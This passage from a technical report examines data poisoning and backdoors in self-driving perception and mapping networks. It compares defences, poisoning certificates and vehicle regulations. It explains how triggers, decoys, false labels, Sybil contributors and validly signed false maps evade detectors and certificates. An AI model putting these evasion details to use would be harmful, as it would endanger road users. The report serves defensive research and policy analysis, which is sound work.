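| Three detectors of manipulated images | Mud on city roads | Flagged 0.6–2.7% of poisoned images |
| A vision-language model looking for anomalies | Mud; cones | Flagged 3%; 6% |
| 50 more training rounds on clean data | Shifted lanes | Success fell from 74% to 64% |
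| Removing 400 of 512 neurons in one layer | Shifted lanes | Success fell from 74% to 16%, clean accuracy from 74% to 21% |
| Smoothing the recorded trajectories | Sudden braking; left turn | Failures fell from 100% to 21–31%; stayed at 100% |
| Limiting each example's influence and adding noise | Sudden braking; left turn | Failures stayed at 100% |

The image detectors look for traces of editing, but the painted trigger covers only a small part of the picture, and a real cone would leave no traces. Further training on clean data weakens the backdoor only slowly, probably because it never penalizes the network's response to the trigger. Removing neurons worked only after it had ruined the lane detector. Smoothing was the most successful defence in the table, but a developer who tested it only against sudden braking would overestimate its protection.

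Parsons and Li didn't test any defences. They argue that a search for unusually bright laser reflections in the training data would also flag ordinary traffic signs, and that removing dense clusters of points could erase distant pedestrians. Both arguments are plausible, but neither shows how many poisoned frames a good filter would miss.

Dey and Islam tested a simple check for false labels, using images of dogs labelled as cats. The check finds the 20 training images most similar to a given image and counts how many have a different label. When it measured similarity with features from the poisoned network, which had already learned to fit the false labels, it ranked a changed label as more suspicious than a correct one only 55 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. With features from a public network that had not been trained on those labels, the figure was 97 percent.

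Good detection didn't always make the retrained network safe. In the truck-and-deer test, the best check removed the backdoor by deleting 6 percent of the training data, while SPECTRE, an established defence, deleted 20 percent and gave a slightly worse result. But on three other pairs, whose classes are more alike, about a quarter of the attack's effect remained after the best check. A rival method ranked false labels better on two of the four pairs, yet on dogs and cats it left 2.6 times as much of the attack's effect as the best check did. An attacker who knew about the best check could also choose labels that evaded it. No check for false labels can find a clean-label attack such as the lidar trigger, because the labels are correct.

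A developer can also search for the trigger itself. Neural Cleanse, a method for image classifiers, looks for a small change that makes a network assign almost any image to the same class. Parsons and Li argue that this doesn't carry over to a lidar detector, which outputs a varying number of objects and could have a trigger of almost any three-dimensional shape. The decoys used by Chen and colleagues make a search even harder, because a tester who drove one car past the agent would see normal behaviour and might never try two at once.

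If the developer suspects one contributor or labelling company, it can use provenance records to remove that source's data, retrain from scratch, and examine the scenes where the old and new networks disagree. The developer then doesn't have to guess the trigger, as long as some of those scenes contain it. This method won't help if honest vehicles recorded the trigger, as they might with a misleading line painted on the road.

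## Proving limits on the effect of poisoned data

A defence that stops known backdoors may fail against new ones. Smoothing recorded trajectories, for example, weakened one driving backdoor but had no effect on another. A poisoning certificate proves a limit on the effect of every attack up to a stated size, including attacks not yet invented. Researchers can compute such certificates for classifiers of small images and for some simple networks that output a single number, but not yet for networks that output bounding boxes or lane lines.

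### What a certificate guarantees

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, define the guarantee in a form that amounts to

for every training set D′ in T(D), the network M(D′) has property P.

- D is the training set that the developer holds.
- T(D) contains every training set that the attacker's allowed changes could produce from D. The attacker might be able to remove up to *n* samples, replace up to *n* with anything at all, or change up to *n* labels by a limited amount.
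- M is the training procedure, including the order of the data, the network's starting values and settings such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.
- P is the guaranteed property, such as "the network classifies this image as a stop sign" or "the average steering error stays below a given value".

A certificate holds only for the changes it names. Proof against 20 changed labels offers no protection against 20 added images.

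The developer usually has the possibly poisoned data rather than the clean data, but the proof works in both directions. If the two sets differ by no more than the certified amount, a network trained on the clean set would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, so Sosnin and colleagues separate predictions certified as stable from those certified as correct. The developer needs separate evidence that the attacker stayed within the limit, such as control over who can contribute data.

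A certificate against evasion attacks proves that a trained network's output stays the same when someone alters the input within a limit. A poisoning certificate instead covers changes to the network while the input stays fixed. A backdoor attack involves both kinds of change, because the attacker poisons the training data and then adds a trigger to the input at driving time. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested this combination on retinal scans. Allowing changes of just 0.009 to each input value reduced the certified accuracy below 50 percent, and they note that the network was highly sensitive to altered inputs even without poisoning.

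An older kind of certificate limits the average error. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) provides one for classifiers trained after a filter removes unusual examples. For a classifier that tells handwritten ones from sevens, the test error could not exceed 7 percent if the poisoned data did not influence the filter. When the filter also learned from the data, 30 percent of which was poisoned, an attack raised the error to 40 percent. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, point out that such guarantees assume the test data resembles the clean training data and don't apply to any specific input. A car's network could therefore stay within an average limit and still misread the same junction every day.

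### Partition aggregation

Levine and Feizi's method certifies individual predictions by limiting how many models a training sample can affect:

1. Software calculates a number from each sample, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, and uses it to assign the sample to one of *k* groups. The number depends only on that sample, so adding or removing others doesn't move it.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each group. The training procedure is fully repeatable, so the same group always produces the same model.
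3. Every model votes on a new image, and the class with the most votes wins. If two classes tie, the one listed first wins.

An inserted or removed sample changes one group and therefore at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The prediction therefore holds for up to

(winner's votes − runner-up's votes) / 2

insertions or removals, rounded down. If the runner-up would win a tie, the formula counts one extra vote for it.

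Suppose 250 models cast 160 votes for "stop sign" and 71 for "speed limit". The gap is 89, so the certificate covers 44 insertions or removals. If 44 votes switched to "speed limit", the result would be 116 to 115, and one more switch could reverse it. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because changing its pixel sum may move it to another group, so the certificate covers only 22 altered images. Even a unanimous vote of 250 models couldn't certify more than 125 insertions or removals.

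Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The median certificate in the table is the number of changes at which half of all test images still have a correct, certified answer. The last two rows cover attackers who can change only labels, so every model can also learn from all the images without their labels.

| Dataset and allowed changes | Models | Accuracy without attack | Median certificate |
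|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, insertions or removals | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits, insertions or removals | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs, insertions or removals | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs, insertions or removals | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs, insertions or removals | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs, insertions or removals | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Photographs, changed labels | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |
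| Traffic signs, changed labels | 400 | 95.8% | 176 |

Using more models raises the maximum certificate but leaves less training data for each. With 100 models, each learned 43 types of traffic sign from about 390 images, or roughly nine per type, and was right only 36 percent of the time. As a result, the votes were more scattered and the gaps between vote counts shrank.

These certificates cover less poisoning than researchers have used in demonstrated attacks. The traffic-sign certificate covers 20 signs, or 0.05 percent of the training set, while Parsons and Li poisoned 0.5 percent of the frames in their lidar attack. The label certificate for photographs covers 392 changes, but the false-label attack that made a model classify trucks as deer changed 1,500 labels in the same dataset.

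### Larger datasets

In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) applied the method to 1.28 million small images in 1,000 classes. A single model classified 52.5 percent of images correctly, compared with 35.9 percent for three models voting together and 18.3 percent for 16. With 16 models, a certificate can cover at most eight inserted or removed training images.

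Wang and Feizi made each network narrower as the number of networks grew, so training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large one. But classifying images took about six to eight times as long, which matters more on a vehicle than in a data centre.

They suggest estimating the largest useful number of models by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of samples one model needs to be accurate enough. If a traffic-light classifier needs 100,000 images and a fleet supplies ten million, the developer can train about 100 models. The certificate can then cover at most 50 insertions, or 0.0005 percent of the data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates by using each sample to train several models, which are assigned in a fixed pattern. However, *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*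 (2022) argues that if its conjecture is true, no defence can beat partition aggregation by more than a constant factor when both use the most data-efficient training method. Much larger certificates would then require models that learn from fewer examples.

Voting can also help beyond the certified limit, though without a guarantee. When Wang and Feizi poisoned 32 images with a large black square, the backdoor worked 70 percent of the time on a single network and 23 percent of the time when 16 models voted. With 384 poisoned images, it worked 97 percent of the time against the 16 models.

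The results also suggest that the number of poisoned samples matters, not only their share. Each of the 16 models was trained on about the same share of poisoned images as the single network, but on far fewer of them. Wang and Feizi attribute the weaker attack to this smaller number, although the models were also narrower.

Wang and Feizi add the assumption that a backdoor's trigger does not already fool models trained on clean data. The certificate proves only that poisoning didn't change the answer for an image containing the trigger. Parsons and Li's lidar trigger may not satisfy that assumption.

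### Assigning data by contributor

Counting individual samples works poorly for a fleet, because one hostile car can send thousands of frames. If it sends 1,000 frames and software assigns them at random to 250 groups, about 245 groups will receive at least one. The attacker can influence almost every model, so a certificate for 44 frames is of little use.

The developer could instead assign all the data from one contributor to the same group. Levine and Feizi don't test this, but their proof still applies, because it needs only a fixed rule that keeps each source of change within one group. The vote of 160 to 71 would then hold against 44 hostile contributors, however many frames each sends. A contributor who alters data instead of adding it would also count only once, because the group depends on the contributor's identity, not the pixels.

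This certificate depends on the identities being genuine. An attacker with 45 fake identities (a Sybil attack) exceeds the limit, so the guarantee no longer applies, even though the proof is still correct. The developer also has to link all of a car's recordings, which conflicts with the use of changing pseudonyms. Contributors differ in how much they send and where they drive, so some models would learn from little data or from a single town.

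If an attacker leaves an odd object by a busy road, hundreds of honest cars may record it. Assigning data to models by contributor would spread those recordings across the models. Assigning data by location would confine them to one model, along with the labels from a false map entry. But each model would then learn from fewer places, and map-drawing networks already do much worse on unfamiliar roads.

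A labelling company is an even larger source. If three companies label equal shares of the data, protecting against one dishonest company requires the developer to train a separate model on each company's share and accept an answer only when all three models agree. One dishonest company could have decided a two-to-one vote.

### Abstract gradient training

Abstract gradient training certifies a single network instead of a vote among networks. During training, it calculates lower and upper bounds on every parameter, or number the network learns. The parameter must stay within these bounds under any attack within the allowed limit. After training, the method uses the final bounds to calculate the range of possible outputs for an input. A prediction of "stop sign" is certified if the lowest possible score for that class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

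In each training step, the software first bounds the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would most quickly reduce the error. With a learning rate α, the new bounds are

new lower bound = old lower bound − α × highest gradient

new upper bound = old upper bound − α × lowest gradient.

In a simple example, a model with one parameter θ predicts θ·x and minimises the mean squared error. Every input in a batch of four is 1, the labels average 1, θ starts at 0 and the learning rate α is 0.1. The gradient is 2(θ − average label), which is −2 at the start, so one step of ordinary training moves θ to 0.2. An attacker who can change one label by up to 0.4 can move the average by up to 0.1 either way. The gradient then lies between −2.2 and −1.8, and the step moves θ to between 0.18 and 0.22.

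In the next batch, with the same averages and the same allowance, the lowest gradient is 2(0.18 − 1.1) = −1.84 and the highest is 2(0.22 − 0.9) = −1.36. The new bounds are

0.18 + 0.136 = 0.316 and 0.22 + 0.184 = 0.404.

No attack can reach either value. The lower bound combines θ = 0.18 with a gradient that occurs only when θ = 0.22, and the real range is 0.324 to 0.396. The excess builds up, and after ten such steps the calculated interval is 1.04 wide, while the real range is 0.18 wide.

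In a real network, the calculation also picks the worst *n* samples separately for each parameter, although an attacker has to choose the same samples for all of them. It allows *n* poisoned samples in every batch, which may add up to far more than the stated total. If the attacker can insert arbitrary samples, training has to cap each sample's gradient, because one extreme sample could otherwise move the parameters without limit.

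In their 2024 paper, Sosnin and colleagues explain that useful certificates often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than normal. The bounds are looser for deeper networks, and they are looser when a model chooses among many classes than when it outputs a number or a yes-or-no answer. The certificate applies only to one fixed order of the data and one set of starting values. The calculation usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

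They compared the method with partition aggregation on handwritten digits with changed labels. Partition aggregation gave stronger guarantees at every attack size, but it needed 3,000 models. In 2025, Sosnin and colleagues put the training time for those models at about 20 hours, compared with a few seconds for their own, smaller model. The training times Levine and Feizi report add up to about eight hours, not counting one earlier round of training on the unlabelled images. A developer could also train many of the models in parallel.

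### A certificate for steering angles

Both papers on abstract gradient training include a driving task in which a network called PilotNet predicts a steering angle from a camera image. Sosnin and colleagues first trained the network on five videos from a public dataset recorded by Udacity, an online education company. They then retrained only its last few layers on a sixth video with difficult lighting, and assumed an attacker could change some of that video's steering labels by a limited amount.

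The extra training improved steering predictions on the sixth video. The guaranteed limit on the average squared error rose with the number of labels the attacker could change, and rose much faster when each label could change by more. One example shows the resulting range of steering angles for individual images when the attacker could change 300 labels by up to 0.01 each.

This result is the closest to driving among the certificates described here, but it rests on the generous assumption that the images, the first five videos and the layers trained on them are all clean. It therefore doesn't cover an attacker who adds a trigger to an image. It also doesn't cover how the car responds on the road, where a small steering error changes what the camera records next.

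### Computing the exact worst case

A failed certificate doesn't show that an attack exists, because the intervals are wider than the real range. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes this uncertainty by writing the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem. For each sample, a yes-or-no variable records whether the attacker changes it, and equations describe how the changes affect the parameters.

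A solver then searches for the most damaging attack while lowering a limit on the damage any attack can do. When the damage from the best attack found equals the limit, that attack is the worst possible and the limit is an exact certificate. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid certificate, though a looser one.

The tests used models with a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training samples. On a set of 100 points in two classes, the solver found the exact worst case within an hour only when the attacker could change fewer than six labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five of 100 labels and 1.2 billion to choose six. The solver rules out most combinations without trying them, but the limits it calculates become looser as the attacker can change more labels. The number of labels isn't the only factor, since the researchers report an optimal attack that changed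 50 labels on a medical task with 320 samples and a numerical output.

Earlier interval-based methods could certify none of the predictions in these tests. Sosnin and colleagues had already compared the interval method with the exact formulation in 2025, using a model with ten parameters and 128 training points, one of which could have a false label. The interval method took 2.2 seconds and produced bounds with a total width of 339.7 across all parameters. The exact formulation took 54 minutes and reduced the total width to 15.3, about 1/22 of the interval method's result.

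| | Partition aggregation | Abstract gradient training | Mixed-integer certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | A prediction stays the same for a stated number of insertions and removals | Outputs or average error stay within calculated bounds | The exact worst case, if the solver finishes |
| Main condition | Repeatable training and a fixed rule for assigning data | Fixed data order and starting values | Fixed data order and starting values |
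| Cost | Training and running many models | Usually less than twice normal training | Up to an hour or more for tiny models |
| Largest model tested | 16 image classifiers voting together | PilotNet, with only its last layers certified | One linear layer |
| Size of dataset | 1.28 million small images | One driving video for the certified training | 320 samples |

### Boxes and lane lines

No published certificate against data poisoning appears to exist for object detection or segmentation (labelling every pixel). *AutoDetect* (2025) presents a method for detecting poisoning attacks on object detectors, but does not prove a limit on their effect. It cites DetectorGuard, a provable defence for object detectors, but that defence protects a trained detector against patches that hide objects, not against poisoned training data.

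Partition aggregation needs answers that models can vote on. Two models may classify a sign identically, but they will almost never draw a lane line with exactly the same 20 points. A developer could ask the models narrower questions, such as whether a road edge passes within half a metre of a given point. The developer could also take the median of the positions the models predict. With 25 models and at most four affected by poison, the median that clean data would have produced lies between the 9th and 17th of the sorted positions from models trained on the data in hand. If those two positions are 20 centimetres apart, the poison can have moved the median by at most 20 centimetres.

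That calculation assumes all 25 models drew the same line. At a fork, some may draw the left branch, some the right, and some nothing. Software would have to match the lines first, and the attacker could try to change the matching. Taking the median point by point could also produce a line that crosses a kerb even if no model's line does. A useful certificate would cover the whole line, or the path the planner derives from it.

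Abstract gradient training is better suited to numerical outputs such as positions, but its bounds are harder to calculate for map-drawing networks. If poisoned data can change which prediction MapTR pairs with a true lane line during training, the bounds have to cover every possible pairing. The intervals would also widen far more in deep networks with many rounds of attention than in the shallow networks in these tests.

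### Pretraining and automatic labels

Developers often start with a network that someone else trained on outside data. If all the models in a vote start from that network, one poisoned sample in its training data could affect every vote. The proof for partition aggregation then holds only if the developer trusts the starting network. The steering certificate has the same gap because it assumes the first five videos are clean. A developer could narrow the gap by pretraining on recordings from its own vehicles and using outside data only to train the last layers.

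Automatic labelling also connects groups if one network labels all the recordings, because poison in that network's training data can reach every group through the labels. The certificates for changed labels also assume clean images, which is reasonable if the only outside source is a map that supplies labels. If strangers' cars supply the images too, the developer needs the weaker certificates for inserted samples.

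### Fleet data that keeps changing

Counting successive video frames separately makes a certificate look larger than it is. At ten frames a second, the 20 insertions in the traffic-sign result amount to two seconds of driving. A developer should therefore count drives, contributors or places, depending on what an attacker can control. A certificate will cover fewer of these larger units, because a fleet has far fewer contributors than frames.

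The way a fleet selects recordings can also violate the assumption that poison leaves the other samples unchanged. If fleet software saves scenes that the current network handles badly, earlier poison in that network may change which clean recordings the fleet uploads next. The training sets with and without the attack could then differ by thousands of samples, even though the attacker sent only a few.

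Each new training run needs a new certificate. If the developer starts from the previous network, the bounds must also cover any effect earlier poison may have had on it, so they widen with each release. Training from scratch avoids this widening but leaves the old poison in the data, and an attacker can keep adding to it.

Wang and Feizi describe temporal aggregation, a method for data that arrives over time. It trains each model on data from a different period and certifies predictions against attacks that were too recent or too brief to change the majority vote. An attacker who controlled some cars for two weeks could then affect only the models trained on data from those weeks. But a new road layout also appears only in the latest data, so the older models could outvote the few trained on it.

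## What standards and regulations require

Regulators don't yet require carmakers to certify that their systems resist data poisoning. United Nations rules mostly require a manufacturer to show that it identifies and manages risks. Those risks can include a false lane in a map, but the rules don't set a limit on the error. An American rule instead restricts which companies may supply a car's connectivity hardware and driving software.

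### Cyber security under UN Regulation 155

Manufacturers must meet the UN's vehicle regulations to get a new vehicle type approved in countries that apply them, including EU members, Japan and the United Kingdom. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires authorities to assess cyber security in two stages. An authority first certifies the manufacturer's cyber security management system, the processes the company uses to find and treat risks until the last vehicle of a type goes out of use. The certificate lasts up to three years. The authority then approves each vehicle type after checking the manufacturer's documents and testing a sample of the security measures on a vehicle.

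For each vehicle type, the manufacturer has to assess the risks from its suppliers and from "interactions with any external systems". These systems include map servers and other companies' cars that send messages. Drivers who contribute to a crowdsourced map usually have no contract with the manufacturer, but the assessment must still cover the server they report to.

An annex lists threats that every assessment must consider. Several match the attacks on outside data closely, and others match only in part.

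| Attack | Closest entry in the threat list | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| False messages from other vehicles, false satellite signals | Spoofing by impersonation; malicious messages between vehicles | Named directly |
| One attacker posing as many cars | Sybil attack | Covers fake vehicles "on the road", not fake contributors to a map server |
| False data from a genuine supplier | Malicious messages of a kind normally sent by the manufacturer or a supplier | Fits if someone acted maliciously |
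| Old map sent again | Replay attack | Fits, though the example concerns software |
| Map update blocked | Attack that stops a server providing services | Fits |
| Map altered before the supplier signs it | Insider attack on a server; software corrupted before an intact update | Fits if the map counts as software |
| Poisoned training data | Software corrupted before an intact update | Not named, but the result is similar |
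| Misleading line painted on the road | None | The regulation defines cyber security by threats to electronic components |

The annex also lists protections: the vehicle has to verify the authenticity and integrity of messages to counter spoofing, and the manufacturer has to store cryptographic keys securely to counter Sybil attacks. Neither protection shows that a correctly signed message is true. The role of cryptography also caused disagreement. According to *UN R155* (2023) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, the engineering body SAE International called cryptographic authentication a possible remedy for spoofing but warned that one reading of the annex could restrict vehicle design.

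The regulation's main text requires the manufacturer to provide another appropriate protection if a listed one is "not relevant or not sufficient" for a risk. A manufacturer that identifies false but correctly signed map data as a risk therefore can't rely on the signature alone. It might compare the map with data from the car's own sensors, or require reports from several fleets. But the regulation doesn't specify how far a lane may be out of place or how many contributors must agree. It requires "proportionate" protection and a response "within a reasonable timeframe", and the approval authority judges both.

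Robotaxis complicate this division of duties because the company that runs the fleet may also choose and distribute the maps. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) records a British proposal of April 2026 to amend the tables of threats and protections to cover risks involving operators. The proposal's threats include spoofing, Sybil attacks and changes to data held in the vehicle.

### Whether a map update is a software update

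UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to control software updates. It defines software as the part of an electronic control system that consists of digital data and instructions, and an update as a package that brings the software to a new version. A lane map stored in the driving computer consists of digital data, so a new version can reasonably count as an update. But the definition doesn't mention maps, and it fits less well when a car downloads small map tiles as it drives. A live warning or object list from another car is a message rather than a new version of anything in the vehicle.

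If a map update counts as a software update, the manufacturer must record versions, assess whether the change affects safety or an approved system, protect the package from tampering, and have suitable processes for verifying and validating the software. If an update fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This last rule covers only failed installations, so it doesn't protect against a false map that installs correctly.

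A map can affect safety, since Waymo's interim remedy for its flooding recall included map changes. But the authority can't practically review every road closure in a map that changes hourly. It could instead review the process that produces and checks the changes, with closer attention to changes that open a road or remove a barrier.

A retrained neural network fits the definition more easily than a map does. The manufacturer must protect the new version and assess its effect on safety, but these steps can miss a backdoor, because a network that contains one can arrive unaltered and pass ordinary tests.

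### Voluntary standards for threats and datasets

Carmakers use the threat analysis in ISO/SAE 21434, a standard that is voluntary unless a contract or law makes it binding. Regulation 155 doesn't require the standard, and UNECE names it only in a footnote, as an example of the knowledge that staff at approval authorities should have. *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the vehicle-security company VicOne, also describes the regulation's two approvals separately from the standard.

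Two analyses could both follow the standard and reach different conclusions, depending on what the engineers decide to protect. Engineers who list "the map file" may conclude that a signature is enough, while those who list "the correct position of the lane boundary" also have to consider false reports, errors in the supplier's software and a wrong vehicle pose.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is also voluntary, and it is a publicly available specification, a type of ISO document that hasn't gone through the full process for an international standard. It treats a dataset as something engineers specify, build, check and maintain, and it includes an analysis of how faults in the data could make the trained system unsafe. A developer who takes lane labels from a map could use this process to look for the pose errors that Blumberg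 and colleagues found harmful. The specification is mainly about safety, so the developer still needs a threat analysis for deliberate poisoning. It doesn't require proof that poisoned samples can't change the network's output.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

UN Regulation 185 covers vehicles whose software does all the driving. The UN's vehicle forum voted for it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Both that article and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected start date about a month after the vote. But in a formal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls the regulation a draft. Countries have six months from the notice to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them do. The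 earliest it can take effect is therefore the end of January 2027, unless the timetable changes.

The regulation is based on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the safety case consists of claims, arguments and supporting evidence, and that the approval authority reviews it. The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system and monitor its vehicles after sale. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

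Under the general duty, a manufacturer whose vehicles depend on an outside map would presumably have to argue that they stay safe when the map is wrong. The summaries of the regulation by UN News and Connected Automated Driving mention no separate requirement for outside maps, data from other fleets or training data, and they give no limit on map error. The regulation itself may still cover these subjects. The drafters of a parallel global regulation also discussed learned systems, since GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists a paper clarifying that regulation's statement on artificial intelligence.

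Papers from October 2026 show that countries consider the treatment of learned systems unfinished:

- **Driving by one network.** Japan proposed examining whether systems that use a single network from perception to decision need rules of their own. GlobalAutoRegs summarises its concerns, which include the difficulty of reproducing a decision or finding the cause of an accident. Japan also notes that such systems depend less on HD maps, which would reduce the harm from a false map but not from poisoned training data.
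- **Management of training data.** The Netherlands proposed an AI management system covering the data lifecycle, model development and changes to a model, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It would regulate the manufacturer's processes rather than set technical tests, and would avoid a new approval for every model update.
- **Failures across a fleet.** The European Commission suggested requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. It also proposed dividing responsibilities between operators and manufacturers. A false map update that reaches thousands of cars is the kind of failure such a plan would need to cover.

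The European Union has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. A draft of them, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2021), asked manufacturers to describe "maps and positioning" and functions outside the vehicle. The description would show the authority that the vehicle depends on these, but asking for it doesn't by itself require a test with a false map.

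The parallel global regulation does not automatically take effect in the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country starts its own process for adopting such a regulation and can decline to incorporate it. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may cover safety cases and data governance. Comments are open until July 2027.

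### The American rule on suppliers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) enforces the US connected-vehicle rule, which bans certain transactions with suppliers that China or Russia owns, controls, can direct or has jurisdiction over. The rule covers hardware that connects a vehicle to outside networks and software for connectivity or automated driving. Software restrictions begin with model year 2027 and hardware restrictions with model year 2030.

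The US Connected Vehicle Rule has a partly different aim from protecting cars against false data. Automotive Logistics' *US Department of Commerce denies Polestar authorisation under Connected Vehicle Rule* cites concern about the data that connected cars could collect. The rule also targets software that runs in the car, so it probably wouldn't cover a map file, even when it covers the program that reads the map.

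A company can apply for a specific authorisation to make an otherwise banned transaction. CollisionWeek's *Polestar Refocuses on Europe After U.S. Denies Connected Vehicle Rule Authorization* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department refused one to Polestar, the Swedish electric-car maker. Polestar announced the refusal on 25 June and can't sell cars in the United States from model year 2027 onward. No document giving the department's reasons appears to be public, so it's unclear whether anyone found a fault in Polestar's software.

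Chinese links don't always rule out authorisation. Automotive Logistics reports that Volvo Cars received one on 26 May, although its main owner is the Chinese group Geely, which also has close ties to Polestar. Changing a vehicle's equipment can matter too. Waymo's newest robotaxi uses a vehicle from Zeekr, another Geely brand. Waymo says the vehicles arrive without connectivity hardware and that it installs its own, according to Blaze Media's opinion piece *Washington blocked Polestar. So why are Chinese-built robotaxis on American streets?* (2026), which questions whether anyone independent has checked the complete vehicle.

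Since June 2026, suppliers can also have their products listed on an Approved Supplier Registry. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Authorization 3* (2026), a carmaker can use a product without obtaining a specific authorisation if the registry lists the supplier and that product together. The carmaker must monitor the registry for changes and declare the product to the Department of Commerce. The law firm Akin confirms in *Commerce Establishes Approved Supplier Registry Under Connected Vehicles Rule* (2026) that the general authorisation permits transactions that the rule would otherwise ban.

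### A false map from an approved supplier

Suppose a supplier on the registry sends a map update that places both boundaries of a lane a metre to the left of their true position along 50 metres of road. The supplier's software accepted false reports from contributors, and the supplier's server then signed the result. The signature is valid, the version is new, and the lane's shape breaks no ordinary rule of road geometry.

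| Instrument | Binding? | Effect on the false map |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Yes, where countries apply it | The signature check passes; the manufacturer needs a further check if it identified this risk |
| UN Regulation 156 | Yes, where countries apply it | Protection against tampering passes; validation may catch the error if the map counts as software |
| UN Regulation 185 | Not before it takes effect | The result depends on how the safety case deals with wrong maps |
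| ISO/SAE 21434 | No | The result depends on whether engineers chose to protect the lane's true position |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Dataset checks may catch the error before it becomes a training label |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Yes, in the United States | The supplier's approval stays valid; the rule includes no check of the lane |

The American rule gives the least protection here. If the supplier had no links to China or Russia, it wouldn't need the registry. The rule could also block an accurate map program from a banned supplier while allowing the program that delivers the false lane. Removing the supplier from the registry later would restrict future transactions but wouldn't correct the map in cars already on the road.

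Regulation 155 is a better basis for catching the error, but only if the manufacturer has turned the regulation's general duty into a specific test. The manufacturer could, for example, shift test maps by 25 centimetres, half a metre and a metre, then record whether the car leaves its real lane and how soon it raises an alarm. 5GAA's required trust levels could help set limits for accepting data, though its worked example checks how a sender handles data rather than where the lane is.

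Another weakness is that the authority tests a sample vehicle before approval, but a false map update may arrive years later and reach the fleet within a day. Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to monitor continually, but it only has to report to the authority at least once a year. The manufacturer therefore needs its own way to detect the error and withdraw the map.

The case for restricting suppliers is stronger when the threat is a hidden function in software. A hostile supplier could deliver accurate maps and networks that work correctly for years, then activate a backdoor that tests with false maps wouldn't reveal. Excluding the supplier removes that route even if no one finds the backdoor. But excluding a supplier doesn't protect against an attacker who breaks into an approved one or sends it false reports through ordinary contributors.
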